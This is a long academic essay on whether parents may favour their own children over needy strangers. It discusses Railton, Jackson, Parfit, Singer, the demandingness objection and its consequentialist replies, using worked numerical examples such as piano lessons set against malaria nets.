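In Railton's main example, Juan and his wife Linda live apart and usually see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to be with her. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton stipulates that the donation would have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt, and that Juan knows it.

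Railton concludes that Juan's trip is wrong but that his character may be the best one available to him. To have stayed at home and written the cheque, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might become more cynical and self-centred. Suppose that over a lifetime his devotion leads him to miss ten chances to do more good, each worth five units. A less devoted Juan would gain those 50 units, but if he also lost warmth and energy worth 200 units, the world would be 150 units worse off. The devoted Juan would then act wrongly ten times, but we would have no reason to wish he were different. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls such acts "blameless wrongdoing".

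The piano mother is in the same position. If she buys the lessons out of love, she does the wrong thing, but perhaps from the best motives she could have. As Lange points out, this approach creates no real options. Favouring one's family is required when it does the most good and wrong otherwise, however forgivable.

Most people would probably say Juan did nothing wrong. Railton suggests that they may be reacting less to the visit itself than to the kind of man who would have stayed at home. Some evidence supports this, since people in Hughes's experiments thought impartial people lacked empathy. But although most people who read about Susan said she should pay for her grandson's car repairs, they rated her as equally moral when she bought mosquito nets instead. If their advice had been a disguised judgement of her character, they should have thought less of her for buying the nets.

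Another objection is that Juan's love depends on the wrong conditions. Railton says that Juan would try to live differently if he stopped thinking his life was morally defensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that the conditions governing a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is, so a consequentialist can't solve the problem just by having warmer motives. Railton answers that moral conditions are common in good relationships, and that a critic would have to show that Juan's condition would ruin his marriage.

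This answer works better for marriage than for parenthood. Many people would leave a spouse who turned out to be cruel, but Railton himself describes the commitment of parent to child as "remarkably non-contingent". A sophisticated consequentialist could reply that the best disposition for a parent is one that never lapses, even when acting on it does harm overall. That would give children the security they need, but the parent would have to keep a commitment that could repeatedly lead her to act wrongly by her own standard.

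Some utilitarians see less need to separate motives from the standard. According to *The Alienation Objection*, utilitarian motives can include direct concern for particular people. On this view, wanting everyone to do well includes wanting this girl to do well for her own sake. That makes utilitarians seem less cold, but it doesn't change what the mother should do with the money, since she ought to care about each child with malaria in the same way.

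### Acting on what one knows

Under Railton's standard, the right act is whatever would actually turn out best, which people often can't know. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, judges acts by what the person had reason to expect. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, illustrates the difference with Jill, who chooses one drug over another because she knows it is more likely to relieve the symptoms. The other drug turns out to have been better. Jill chose wrongly by Railton's standard but rightly by Jackson's.

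Jackson holds that people should maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He argues that this favours helping friends and family, because people can better predict how their actions will affect a small, familiar group. If a father has a 90% chance of doing his son 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing a stranger 30 units, the expected values are 9 and 6, so he should help his son even if he gives both equal weight. Unlike Railton's Juan, who merely has a good character, the father does the right thing.

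The argument depends on the numbers, though. If the father's chance of helping the stranger rises from 20% to 50%, the expected value is 15, and he should help the stranger. He doesn't need to know the stranger, because a charity can investigate for him. Jackson claims that it is morally efficient for everybody to look after their own friends and family, which Crooked Timber (2003) describes as "bold". The claim may be roughly true among families with similar incomes and needs, but it is much less plausible when some families are choosing piano teachers and others can't afford mosquito nets. The piano mother already knows that her money would do more good abroad, so Jackson's argument gives her no reason to keep it.

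Knowledge also seems to be the wrong basis for a parent's duty. A nanny may know a boy's needs better than his father does, but that wouldn't make her more responsible for him than his father is. And if the father knows no more about his son than about a stranger, most people would say that he still has a special duty to his son and has neglected it.

According to Heydari Fard, Jackson thinks a rightly motivated person's desires rank outcomes impartially. On this view, a father who helps his son because he loves him more than other children may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Heydari Fard objects that desires depend heavily on influences people don't control, and a parent's love seems a good example.

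The Crooked Timber post proposes a different impartial argument. Behind a "veil of ignorance", where we didn't know who we would turn out to be, we would probably choose a world in which parents love their children and pay them special attention over one in which everybody tries to maximise happiness. Such attention would then be permissible and perhaps obligatory. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules it would be best for people to accept, argue similarly. But behind the veil, any of us might turn out to be a child with malaria. We would then want our parents to love us, but we would also want richer parents to spend less on piano lessons and more on mosquito nets.

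### Parfit's parents

Sidgwick, Railton and Jackson defended impartial theories against common-sense morality, while Parfit argued that common-sense morality has a serious problem of its own. In a simple version of his problem about parents, Anna and Ben have one child each. Each parent can give either 3 units of benefit to their own child or 5 units to the other's child, and neither parent's choice influences the other's.

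| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Anna's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna helps her own child** | Anna's child 3, Ben's child 3 | Anna's child 8, Ben's child 0 |
| **Anna helps Ben's child** | Anna's child 0, Ben's child 8 | Anna's child 5, Ben's child 5 |

Suppose Anna and Ben can each give either 3 units to their own child or 5 to the other's. Whatever Ben does, Anna's child gets 3 more units if Anna helps her own child. Her child gets 3 instead of 0 if Ben helps his own, and 8 instead of 5 if he helps hers. The same is true for Ben. But if both help their own child, each child gets 3, whereas each would get 5 if both helped the other's. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though neither parent is selfish.

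Parfit calls common-sense morality "directly collectively self-defeating" in such cases. It gives Anna and Ben different aims, since each is supposed to make their own child's life go well. When both successfully follow it, each achieves their aim less well than if neither had. Utilitarians avoid this problem because they all have the same aim. Helping the other parent's child adds 5 to the total instead of 3, whatever the other parent does.

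Utilitarianism may be self-defeating in another way. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Smith suggests that if many people tried to maximise the good, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. But this harm comes from trying to follow the theory, and Railton can recommend a less direct approach. Anna and Ben's problem comes from successfully following common-sense morality, so they can't solve it without changing what they do.

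The result doesn't prove that all self-interested or partial action is irrational. An egoist can accept that egoists would all do better by cooperating, because egoism only tells each person how to pursue their own good. Parfit thought the result was more damaging to a morality, which is meant to be a code that everyone follows together. It would be strange to teach all parents a code that leaves their children worse off than if no parent followed it.

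But the problem doesn't show that parents should be impartial either. Anna would like both parents to switch because her own child would get 5 instead of 3. Like the filial son in Mozi's argument, she would be using impartial action as a means to a partial end.

The argument also assumes that each parent can help the other's child. Parents in a poor country with malaria can't do much for the piano mother's daughter. If the mother sends them the money, she is in Anna's position in the bottom left of the table, where her child gets nothing in return. The problem mainly concerns parents with similar means who compete with one another. For example, if every family hires tutors to prepare their children for a selective school, they may all spend a lot of money and much the same children may get in.

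Parfit proposed revising common-sense morality for cases where parents would all do better for their own children by not putting them first. In such cases, he proposed, parents should all stop putting their own children first, at least if enough others do the same. To see how many are enough, imagine 101 parents with one child each. Each can give 3 units to their own child or contribute 5 units, split evenly among the other hundred children, who then get 0.05 units each. If 61 parents contribute, each contributor's child gets 60 × 0.05 = 3 units, the same as if nobody had contributed. If 62 contribute, each contributor's child gets 3.05 units, slightly more than if nobody had.

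A parent still does better for their own child by not contributing. If 62 others contribute, that parent's child gets 3 units from the parent and 3.1 from the others. Unrevised common-sense morality would require every parent to hold out, while the revised version requires them to contribute as long as enough others do. Parents who don't trust one another could support a tax that makes everyone pay for good schools. The revision leaves partiality intact in other cases, including the choice between piano lessons and malaria nets.

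### Projects, relationships and the child herself

Parents may have reasons to favour their children that don't come from the general good. Lange describes three main candidates for the source of such reasons: the parent's projects, the relationship between parent and child, and the value of the child herself.

The project view goes back to Bernard Williams, who thought people have "ground projects" that help make them who they are and give their lives meaning. Raising a child is such a project for many parents, so the piano mother may be permitted to buy the lessons if sharing music with her daughter is an important part of her life. But critics point out that a person can give up a project such as learning the drums without wronging anyone, while a father who loses interest in his son still has to look after him.

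Defenders of the project view can reply that parenthood is a joint project, which one person can't simply abandon, or that the father's duties come from having made a child vulnerable to him. The second reply seems better, because a baby can hardly be a partner in a project. But defenders who give it concede that, although projects can make it permissible for parents to favour their children, parents' special obligations to them need another ground.

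On the relationship view, the relationship itself gives the parent reasons to favour the child. This explains why the father can't walk away, and why a mother owes more to her own daughter than to an equally delightful girl next door. The usual objection is that a mother who gets up at night for a crying baby is thinking about the baby, not about their relationship. Lange quotes the philosopher Simon Keller, who says it would be "depressing" if people were systematically mistaken about their reasons in such cases.

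However, something can give a person a reason to act even when the person isn't thinking about it. A man repaying a friend may think only about how much she needs the money, although he owes it to her because she lent it to him. Defenders of the relationship view can similarly say that valuing a relationship with a child consists largely in paying attention to the child.

Other philosophers appeal to the value of love. *Parental Partiality and Future Children* (Douglas, 2019) discusses John Cottingham's argument that someone who assessed his child's needs as an impartial observer would no longer love the child, and that partiality is therefore part of "one of the highest human goods". This is a good argument for having some partiality in the world, but parents of children with malaria love their children too. If the aim is to protect love, the mother in the piano example might do more for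 it by preventing another parent's bereavement, and her daughter would presumably still feel loved without the lessons.

Keller defends the third view, that the parent's reasons come from the child's own value. Other children may be just as valuable, but on his account the relationship enables this child's value to give this parent special reasons. That fits what the mother is thinking about at night. The main objection is that this view seems to leave strangers with no claims. If another child's value gives me no reason to help her until I have a relationship with her, then I am not putting my daughter ahead of a child who also has a claim on me. Most people think a drowning stranger does have a claim, though perhaps a weaker one.

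A defender could say that the relationship strengthens a reason everyone already has to help the child. This version is more plausible, but it makes the view much more like the relationship view, since the relationship now accounts for all the extra weight.

Another possibility is that parents owe their children something because they brought them into existence. This can't explain the duties of adoptive parents, and Sidgwick thought it would justify too little. If a child's claim rests only on her parents' having created her, he argued, she may have no complaint as long as her life is worth living at all, because without them she would not have existed. He thought no one really believed this, and used it to show that even an apparently obvious basis for parental duty raises problems.

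Douglas tests these theories on a couple who plan to have a child but haven't conceived. They win £10,000 in the lottery and save it for the child's education, though they could have given it to a charity that educates poor children in Africa. Douglas thinks common-sense morality allows them to save it for their child. But the couple have no relationship with the child yet, and there is no particular child for them to love. If a phone call delayed conception by fifteen minutes, they might have a different child and wouldn't feel they had lost anyone.

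Douglas concludes that either couples who have not yet conceived a child have weaker reasons for partiality than parents do, or philosophers have overlooked some of the reasons. The project view explains this case better, since a couple can plan to raise a child before conceiving one. The couple might also be preparing for duties they expect to have, as someone might save for a bill that hasn't arrived.

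All these views can support a parent feeding her own child before a stranger's, but none specifies how much extra weight her child should get. This gap matters because of an objection to special obligations that Lange describes. Imagine that two members of a three-person society become friends. They now do more for each other, and they put the third person last when they can't help everyone. People who already enjoy a good relationship therefore get extra help at the expense of someone who has none. Defenders of special obligations reply that the friends owe each other more without owing the third person any less. But the same money can't pay for both lessons and nets, so parents still need to know how far to favour their own children.

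### How much favouritism is legitimate?

Much of the debate about limits on parents' favouritism concerns equality of opportunity, not total well-being. Egalitarians object when children have better prospects merely because their parents are richer, even if no other use of the money would produce more happiness. A utilitarian might instead object to parents spending money on school fees because it could have saved lives.

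Brighouse and Swift want to preserve the benefits that only close family relationships can provide. Children need love and help to grow into adults who can flourish, and many adults find great value in being responsible for a child's upbringing. O'Brien (2022) explains in *Children, Partiality, and Equality* that Brighouse and Swift protect a type of favouritism only if it is ordinarily necessary for producing these benefits. They therefore defend reading to a child at bedtime, which is part of being close to her, but not leaving her a large estate, since parents and children can be just as close without one. They reject elite private schooling for the same reason.

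Research suggests that bedtime stories give children a surprisingly large advantage. Brighouse and Swift accept this unfairness because eliminating it would damage family life too much.

Their test is hard to apply to the piano lessons. A mother has a good case if she plays duets with her daughter, but a weaker one if she pays a teacher and waits in the car. What counts as necessary is also unclear. No family needs bedtime stories in particular, since they could do jigsaw puzzles together, which might give the child less of an advantage. But if the test only requires families to do *something* together, a wealthy family might use it to defend skiing holidays.

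O'Brien thinks egalitarians should hesitate to treat equality as secondary. He points out that three plausible claims can't all be true: that justice requires equal opportunity, that justice requires letting parents read to their children, and that children won't have equal opportunities if parents read to them. Shlomi Segall has suggested that reading to one's child is unjust but excusable. O'Brien replies that people usually have an excuse when they don't realise what they are doing, whereas well-informed parents know they are giving their children an advantage. He also doubts that parents could stay loving if they believed every night that they were about to commit an injustice.

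His own proposal is that, other things equal, well-off people in a just society would not become parents. People could combine any two of wealth, parenthood and a commitment to equal opportunity, but not all three. He compares a rich person's wish for a child to a taste for rare plover eggs, which other people shouldn't have to subsidise. This proposal has the advantage of never requiring parents to neglect a child who already exists.

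O'Brien denies that the proposal would justify taking children away from rich parents or blaming those parents. He also thinks a rich couple could make up for the injustice by raising children who do enough to promote equality. But he admits that the proposal could apply to far more people than the rich. Parents in all but the poorest classes tend to read to their children and organise activities for them, so it might be unjust for anyone with above-average opportunities to have children. He replies that, on some measures of inequality, moderately well-off parents would add little to it.

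O'Brien thinks the choice between his proposal and Brighouse and Swift's depends on whether people's interest in raising children is more important than their interest in equal opportunity, and he does not claim that his is better. The comparison with plover eggs makes the interest in raising children seem less important than it is, because for many people raising a child is central to a good life. His proposal would let well-off people raise children if they gave up being well off. But two university graduates who gave away their savings would still have large vocabularies and know how to help with homework, so their child would probably keep much of her advantage.

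Inheritance should be an easier case for egalitarians, since few families need large bequests to be close. In *Parental Partiality in Unjust Circumstances*, Gheaus (2026) agrees that societies should abolish inheritance, but she defends some bequests until they do so and provide public safety nets. She thinks parents in these conditions do no wrong in insuring their children against destitution, and that they have a duty to do so, partly because they love their children and partly because they are responsible for bringing them into existence. This duty justifies only bequests that are limited in size and form.

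Gheaus recognises that such bequests are likely to add up to a large amount and make egalitarian reform harder. Insuring children privately in this way is also wasteful. Suppose one child in twenty will eventually need £100,000 to avoid destitution, and nobody can tell which. A public fund could cover them all for an average of £5,000 per child, whereas parents acting alone would each have to set aside £100,000, which many couldn't afford. As in Parfit's problem, parents could do better for their own children by acting together, and Gheaus argues that their duties give them a powerful reason to support public safety nets.

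*Inheritance and the Family* examines five arguments against taxing inheritance, including the claims that parents have a right to benefit their children and that inheritance preserves a sense of continuity and belonging. It finds that none is a strong objection even to a high tax rate, at least if there are special provisions for things like family houses and farms. But it concludes that these concerns carry enough weight to make abolishing inheritance entirely unjust. For example, a public safety net could replace the savings a mother leaves in case her daughter falls ill, but not the farm where the daughter grew up.

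## The argument that impartial ethics asks too much, and the replies

Parents may have reasons to favour their own children, but those reasons don't settle how much a comfortable family may keep while other people die for lack of money. Peter Singer famously argues that it may keep very little. Many philosophers reply that a morality this strict is too demanding for anyone, parent or not.

### A child in a pond

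Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of nine million people in East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, about £52 each, and donors had given £65 million by then. Singer wrote that if he walked past a shallow pond and saw a child drowning in it, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes would get muddy.

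Singer proposed two principles, either of which would explain this judgement. The strong principle is that people ought to prevent bad things whenever they can without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The moderate principle is that they ought to prevent very bad things whenever they can without sacrificing anything morally significant. Neither principle depends on how far away the victim is or how many others could help, so both apply to someone choosing between a new coat and a donation to refugees. Singer concluded that buying clothes just to look well dressed is wrong, and that famine relief is a duty rather than an act of generosity.

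The argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Singer counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a morally important sacrifice, so people who believe in constraints against theft and killing can accept either principle.

But the pond case alone doesn't establish either principle. A duty to rescue people in emergencies one comes across, or a duty to help strangers until one's total sacrifice reaches some limit, would explain the judgement equally well. We can separate these explanations by supposing that another child falls into the pond every ten minutes, day and night. The strong principle would require Singer to live beside the pond, eating and sleeping just enough to keep rescuing. Many people who are certain that he should rescue the first child will be less certain that he must do this, and world poverty is more like the endless series of children than the first one.

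The moderate principle seems easier to live with, but how much it demands depends on what counts as morally significant. In a postscript, Singer conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that someone could think fashionable clothes were morally significant without being obviously irrational. He therefore considered the moderate principle too easy to evade, though he thought most people spend a lot of money on things that don't matter even by their own standards. He had always thought the strong principle was correct.

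### The arithmetic of giving

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10% pay rise benefits a rich person and a poor person equally. On this assumption, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good for someone living on $600 a year as for someone living on $60,000.

Suppose a woman on $60,000 gives away a tenth of her income, and ten people on $600 receive $600 each. If well-being is measured by the natural logarithm of income, she loses 0.105 units and each recipient gains 0.693, or 6.93 in total. Together, the recipients gain about 66 times as much well-being as she loses. She now lives on $54,000, and her next dollar would still be worth 90 times as much to someone on $600. If she was obliged to give the first time because others would gain more than she lost, she is obliged to give again for the same reason.

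She might do even more good by preventing deaths. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has in recent years estimated that its recommended programmes save a life for roughly every $3,000 to $5,500 spent. The table uses $5,000.

| Income she keeps | Worth of her next dollar to someone on $600, compared with its worth to her | Lives she could save each year |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 100 times | 0 |
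| $54,000 | 90 times | 1.2 |
| $30,000 | 50 times | 6 |
| $6,000 | 10 times | 10.8 |
| $600 | Equal | 11.9 |

In practice she would have to stop well before the last row, because if she tried to live on $600 in a rich country, she would soon lose her home, her job and her ability to give. Singer accepts that people who wear themselves out do less good. But if she needs $20,000 a year to stay healthy and employed, she should still give away $40,000 and save eight lives. Keeping another $5,000 to live more comfortably would mean letting one more person die each year.

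### When the giver has a child

Singer's strong principle requires people to give until giving more would cause "oneself and one's dependents" as much suffering as it would relieve. If a mother and daughter share $60,000 equally, each lives on $30,000, and another dollar is worth 50 times as much to a stranger living on $600 as it is to them. For a woman living alone on the same income, the ratio is 100. Leaving practical limits aside, the mother may stop giving when the household is down to $1,200 instead of $600. The strong principle therefore takes the daughter into account only as one more person, with no special claim on her mother.

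Half of the loss falls on the daughter. An option to keep some of the money would not protect her if her mother were eager to give it up, as in the case of the father who gladly gives everything away.

In *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, Sauchelli (2025) points out that consequentialism can demand too much in two ways, by requiring people to maximise the good or by requiring them to be impartial about who benefits. A theory could make one of these demands without the other. For example, a theory that required the mother to consider only her daughter's good, but always to maximise it, would never allow her an evening off.

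### The objection step by step

Miklós and Tanyi (2024), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, reduce the demandingness objection to a short argument. Applied to money, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Consequentialism requires people to give until giving more would cost them as much as it would benefit others.
2. In the world as it is, affluent people would have to give away most of what they have to meet this requirement.
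3. That is an excessive demand.
4. A moral theory that makes excessive demands is mistaken.
5. Therefore consequentialism is mistaken.

The third step is the most controversial. Sobel (2020), in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, illustrates the step's appeal with Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and then returned to Maryland at least 13 times, at great risk to her life, to rescue between 70 and 300 enslaved people. She could probably have made one more trip, and she might have rescued a few more people if she had gone to places easier to reach instead of areas where she had family. A theory that says Tubman acted wrongly by not doing so seems too strict for human beings. But hardly anyone does as much as Tubman, so one could excuse her and still think that most affluent people should give far more than they do.

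The word "excessive" is also ambiguous. Samuel Scheffler's distinction between morality's scope, content and authority helps to separate the possible complaints.

One complaint is that morality intrudes on too many decisions. Cullity's *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2009) calls this dimension of demandingness "breadth". In an example from Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* (2015), someone can spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that could use it to help spare a child a crippling illness. Giving up one bar of chocolate is easy, but someone who gives away every spare pound for the same reason will end up very poor.

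One objection to the content of a moral theory is that it requires too large a sacrifice, such as a kidney or most of a salary. If the objection is correct, the theory is false.

The complaint about authority concerns how strong a reason people have to do what morality requires. A mother might accept that it is morally wrong to buy piano lessons instead of malaria nets, but think she has better reason, all things considered, to buy the lessons. Consequentialism could then be the correct theory of morality even if it were sometimes rational to disobey it. Sobel suspects that some people who think they object to the content of consequentialism actually doubt its authority.

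### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel (2007) asks whose costs the objection counts. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her the kidney, and critics say that this demands too much of him. But if morality permits Joe to keep it, Sally loses her life, which is a bigger loss than his would have been. If the problem were only the size of the cost, Sally's complaint against common-sense morality would be stronger than Joe's against consequentialism.

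Critics of consequentialism must therefore think that the burdens a theory requires people to bear matter more than the burdens it permits to fall on people whom nobody helps. Consequentialists deny this, just as they deny that causing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. Sobel concludes that the objection can't be a fundamental reason to reject consequentialism, because it works only for people who have already rejected part of the theory.

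One reply is that a theory "demands" only what it requires, so Sally's death isn't one of common-sense morality's demands. Liam Murphy measures demands this way, although he too rejects the demandingness objection. Sobel answers by imagining a theory that agrees with common-sense morality except that it lets everyone treat Joe however they like. It requires nothing extra of Joe, but he could reasonably complain that it is very hard on him. If critics insist on the narrower meaning of "demand", they still have to explain why such demands matter more than other burdens.

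Woollard (2016), in *Dimensions of Demandingness*, tries to explain this by arguing that morality should generally be something we can reasonably expect people to choose to follow. Joe has to decide whether to give up his kidney, so the burden on him affects whether he can reasonably be expected to comply, while Sally has no such decision to make. McElwee, in *Demandingness objections in ethics*, likewise holds that the objection concerns the burdens a theory requires people to take on as agents.

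This explains why critics look at what Joe would lose, but it doesn't fully meet Sobel's challenge. Suppose Sally could survive by stealing Joe's kidney. Common-sense morality forbids the theft, and most people think she must obey even though she will die, which is a greater loss than consequentialism required of Joe. To explain why she must accept death while he may refuse an operation, we need a constraint against taking people's organs, and that constraint itself departs from consequentialism.

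Even so, Sobel's argument does not refute the intuition that Joe may keep his kidney. Anyone confident of this has some reason to doubt a theory that says otherwise, even if the explanation turns out to be that allowing a death is less bad than causing one. Sobel accepts that the objection might be a sign of a deeper problem. Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the demands of consequentialism*, adds that consequentialists who accuse their critics of begging the question may do the same by assuming that such intuitions carry little weight.

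York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues against the idea that there is a fixed limit on how much sacrifice morality can require. In his main example, villagers take turns standing guard at night, and each promises to blow a horn if attackers come. Blowing it will draw the attackers to the guard and may get her killed. She must blow it anyway, because she has accepted the others' protection on her nights off and they now rely on hers. York thinks this would be true even if attacks came every few nights, making the duty regularly dangerous.

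Parents also face extreme demands. York imagines terrorists attacking an airport when a parent is closer to the door than their helpless child. The parent must fetch the child before running, even at greater risk to their own life. He adds that feeding and protecting one's children has required great sacrifices from many people, such as those who lived through the famine of 1315–17 and refugees today. In *Differential Demands*, Carbonell similarly argues that common-sense morality requires far more of some people than of others, depending on their relationships and circumstances.

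A defender of the fixed limit could reply that the guard made a promise and most parents chose to have children, so the limit applies only to duties that people haven't taken on. But York also describes a mother paralysed in a road accident whose child may have to sacrifice a great deal to care for her, and nobody chooses to have a mother. The defender could restrict the limit to duties to strangers, but the size of a sacrifice would then no longer explain why it is too much to ask.

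York concludes that critics should ask whether the reasons for a sacrifice are good enough. It would be too much to ask a man to die so that everyone in the world could have a free latte, but not too much to ask a parent to risk death to save a child. This seems right, but it makes the objection harder to state, because critics now need to explain why saving a stranger's life is not a good enough reason to give up $5,000 when saving a daughter's life would be enough to give up almost everything.

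### Letting people count themselves for more

Consequentialists who take the objection seriously have tried to make their theory less demanding. Scheffler proposed a "prerogative" that allows people to give their own interests more weight than other people's. Someone may do less than the best as long as

others' loss ≤ M × the agent's own sacrifice

where the others' loss is what they miss if the agent doesn't do what is best, the sacrifice is what doing it would cost the agent, and M is some number above 1. People may still do what is best if they want to. The prerogative therefore creates real options, which simply giving one's own interests extra weight in the measure of value would not do.

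With logarithmic well-being and recipients on $600, the woman on $60,000 may stop giving once her next dollar is worth no more than M times as much to a recipient as to her. She may keep $6,000 if M is 10 and $30,000 if M is 50. She may stop after giving a tenth of her income only if M is at least 90. But an M of 90 would oblige her to give a kidney to a stranger if the only cost were a one-in-4,000 risk of death, the figure Zell Kravinsky used, because that risk multiplied by 90 is only about a fortieth of a life. No single M seems to permit as much as common-sense morality does in both cases without permitting far too much in others.

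The prerogative also fits parents imperfectly. A mother who loves her daughter can count some of the girl's loss as her own, and so may spend money on her. A father who doesn't care about his son loses little when the boy goes hungry, so the prerogative gives him less reason to feed his son than it gives the mother to help her daughter. It also permits parents to favour their children but never requires them to.

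Shelly Kagan objected that the prerogative would also license harm. Suppose M is 90, and a man could gain 1 unit of well-being by killing his rich uncle for an inheritance, while the uncle would lose 80. The prerogative would permit the killing because 80 is less than 90 × 1, a conclusion almost nobody would accept.

Scheffler could limit the prerogative to harms that people allow, but he would then need a separate reason why people may not cause harm for their own benefit. That reason would amount to a constraint, which he had hoped to avoid. Kagan's objection therefore shows that options are hard to defend without constraints, though someone who already believes in constraints can accept the prerogative without permitting the murder.

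### Doing one's share

Murphy argues that the real problem with consequentialism is unfairness. Under consequentialism, people who are willing to help must make up the difference when others don't do their part. Murphy thinks people have to do only what they would have to do if everyone did their part.

Singer had already considered a version of this idea, the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because there would be enough for the refugees if everyone in his position gave that much. He pointed out that this follows only if the others actually give. When they don't, giving only £5 leaves some people without food that a larger gift would have provided. Murphy can accept this and still hold that the giver has no duty to make up for other people's failures.

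The view that I only have to do my fair share is difficult to accept when children are drowning. Suppose two children are drowning in a pond, and two adults could each easily save one. I pull out the first child, and the other adult walks away. I have done my share, but my clothes are already wet and the second child is still in reach. It would be monstrous to leave, even though I would have had to save only one child if the other adult had helped. I can fairly complain about the adult who left, but the second child has done nothing to lose my help.

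Duties to one's own children work the same way. If a father abandons his family, the mother can't provide only half the children's meals on the grounds that she has done her share. She has a fairness claim against him, perhaps for money, but that doesn't reduce what she owes her children.

Murphy could allow an exception for emergencies and keep the fair-share limit for long-term problems such as poverty. But a child with severe malaria is in an emergency too, so Murphy would have to explain why it matters that the donor can't see the child.

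### Rules that people can live by

In Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, the right rules are those that would do the most good if about 90% of people accepted them. He assumes that people have limited sympathy and are partial to themselves and those close to them. Getting most people to care equally about everyone would take enormous effort, so a less demanding code may do more good overall.

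Hooker adds a rule about preventing disasters when others don't comply, but he limits its demands by adding up a person's sacrifices over time. Suppose a donor has already given $5,000 nine times, and a charity asks again. If she considered only the new $5,000, she would have to give it, since a life is worth far more, and she would face the same argument the next time. Hooker lets her also count the $45,000 she has already given. Once the total is a significant cost to her, she may sometimes refuse.

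In his version, Tim Mulgan asks which moral outlook it would be best to try to teach the next generation. This limits demands for a similar reason, since ordinary children can learn only so much.

Sauchelli doubts that these limits do what their defenders want. Mulgan thinks the right outlook should be justifiable to people in "broken futures", where, for example, climate change has made food and water scarce. It would be hard to justify today's luxuries to them, so the outlook may turn out to be demanding after all. (Parents may find this demand easier to accept than others, since their own children might live in such a future.)

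Sauchelli also argues that people may learn demanding codes more easily than Hooker and Mulgan suppose. Novice Buddhists learn that there is no lasting self, which may encourage a more impartial ethics, and societies have taught people to accept human sacrifice and suicide attacks. These examples show that people can come to believe very surprising things, but they are weaker evidence that most people could learn to give strangers and their own children equal weight for a lifetime. Someone can believe the self is an illusion and still put their own daughter first. Better support may come from the studies in which young children thought strangers had to help and older children often did not think so. If adults teach children these exceptions to the duty to help, it might be fairly easy to stop teaching some of them.

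Sauchelli's last criticism is the most serious. Suppose a man spends fifteen minutes counting blades of grass on his lawn when he could be helping his community. Mulgan's theory might permit this because it would be too difficult to teach people never to waste time. But that difficulty seems the wrong explanation of why he may do it. Sauchelli considers limiting the relevant difficulties to those that come from human nature, but some people are naturally violent, and that is no reason to relax the rule against violence.

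The criticism applies to parents too. Hooker can say that a good code lets parents favour their children because impartiality would be very hard for them to learn. If a drug made it easy to learn, this argument would be much weaker, though children's need for their parents' care might still support letting parents favour them. Many people would think that what parents owe their children doesn't depend on whether the drug exists.

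### Good enough, or merely better

Satisficing consequentialists say that people need only do enough good, and Sobel mentions 70% of the possible total as an example. The woman who could save eight lives a year by living on $20,000 would then have to save 5.6, at a cost of $28,000 a year, which most people would still find very demanding. A lower threshold would be less demanding, but it might also allow a doctor to save only five patients when she could save ten without any sacrifice. Satisficers can avoid this by limiting the sacrifice or effort that morality requires, rather than the amount of good. They must then say how much sacrifice is enough, and York's examples suggest that the answer depends on who needs help and why.

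Alastair Norcross and other scalar consequentialists judge acts only as better or worse. On their view, consequentialism makes no demands, so it can't demand too much. They can praise Tubman without condemning her for the trip she didn't make. But if a father asks whether he must feed his son, they can say only that feeding him is much better than not feeding him. They would give the same kind of answer to the mother who asks whether she must spend the piano money on malaria nets. Scalar consequentialism therefore removes the duty to strangers only by also removing the duty to one's own children.

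### Leaving the work to institutions

Miklós and Tanyi defend "institutional consequentialism". They hold that consequences still determine which acts are right, but that individuals normally follow ordinary moral rules and the duties of their roles, and have a duty to set up and maintain institutions that do good. A tax can spread the cost of helping the poor over millions of people. It also spares them from deciding every day how much to give and to whom, and assures each that others will pay too.

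Parents have another reason to like this arrangement. A mother who gives away half her income when other parents don't may worry that her daughter will fall behind her classmates. If every family pays a similar tax, the daughter loses some comforts but keeps roughly the same place among her peers.

But existing institutions leave many people without help. Miklós and Tanyi reply that individual efforts to help them are either not cost-effective, in which case consequentialism doesn't require them, or not demanding enough to be a problem. They argue that large amounts of private aid can encourage corruption and weaken public services. They accept that people may sometimes have a duty to give to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation, but doubt that many charities could expand enough to make such duties too demanding in general.

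This reply confuses what everyone together could usefully give with what one person could. One woman's eighth gift of $5,000 could still do good as long as the charity needs money for nets, even if a hundred billion dollars of donations might do more harm than good. She can see that few others are giving, and that some governments, such as Britain's, plan to spend less on aid. Better institutions could greatly reduce what consequentialism requires of her, but until they exist she faces much the same demand.

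### Accepting the demand

Singer and Kagan reject the third step of the objection and hold that morality does require this much. Singer writes that people may be reluctant to accept his conclusion, but he can't see why their reluctance counts against it rather than against their ordinary standards. He adds that most people are somewhat selfish, so very few will do all they should, but that this is no evidence that they needn't.

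In *The Limits of Morality*, Kagan challenges both limits on how much good people must do and constraints on how they may do it. He had already complained, in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, that most philosophers permit people to do less than the best without defending this permission. He argues that its agreement with our intuitions "hardly constitutes in itself adequate philosophical justification". Braddock (2013) goes further in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, arguing that these intuitions are unreliable. Bruder and Tanyi (2014) investigate whether most people share them in *Overdemanding consequentialism?*.

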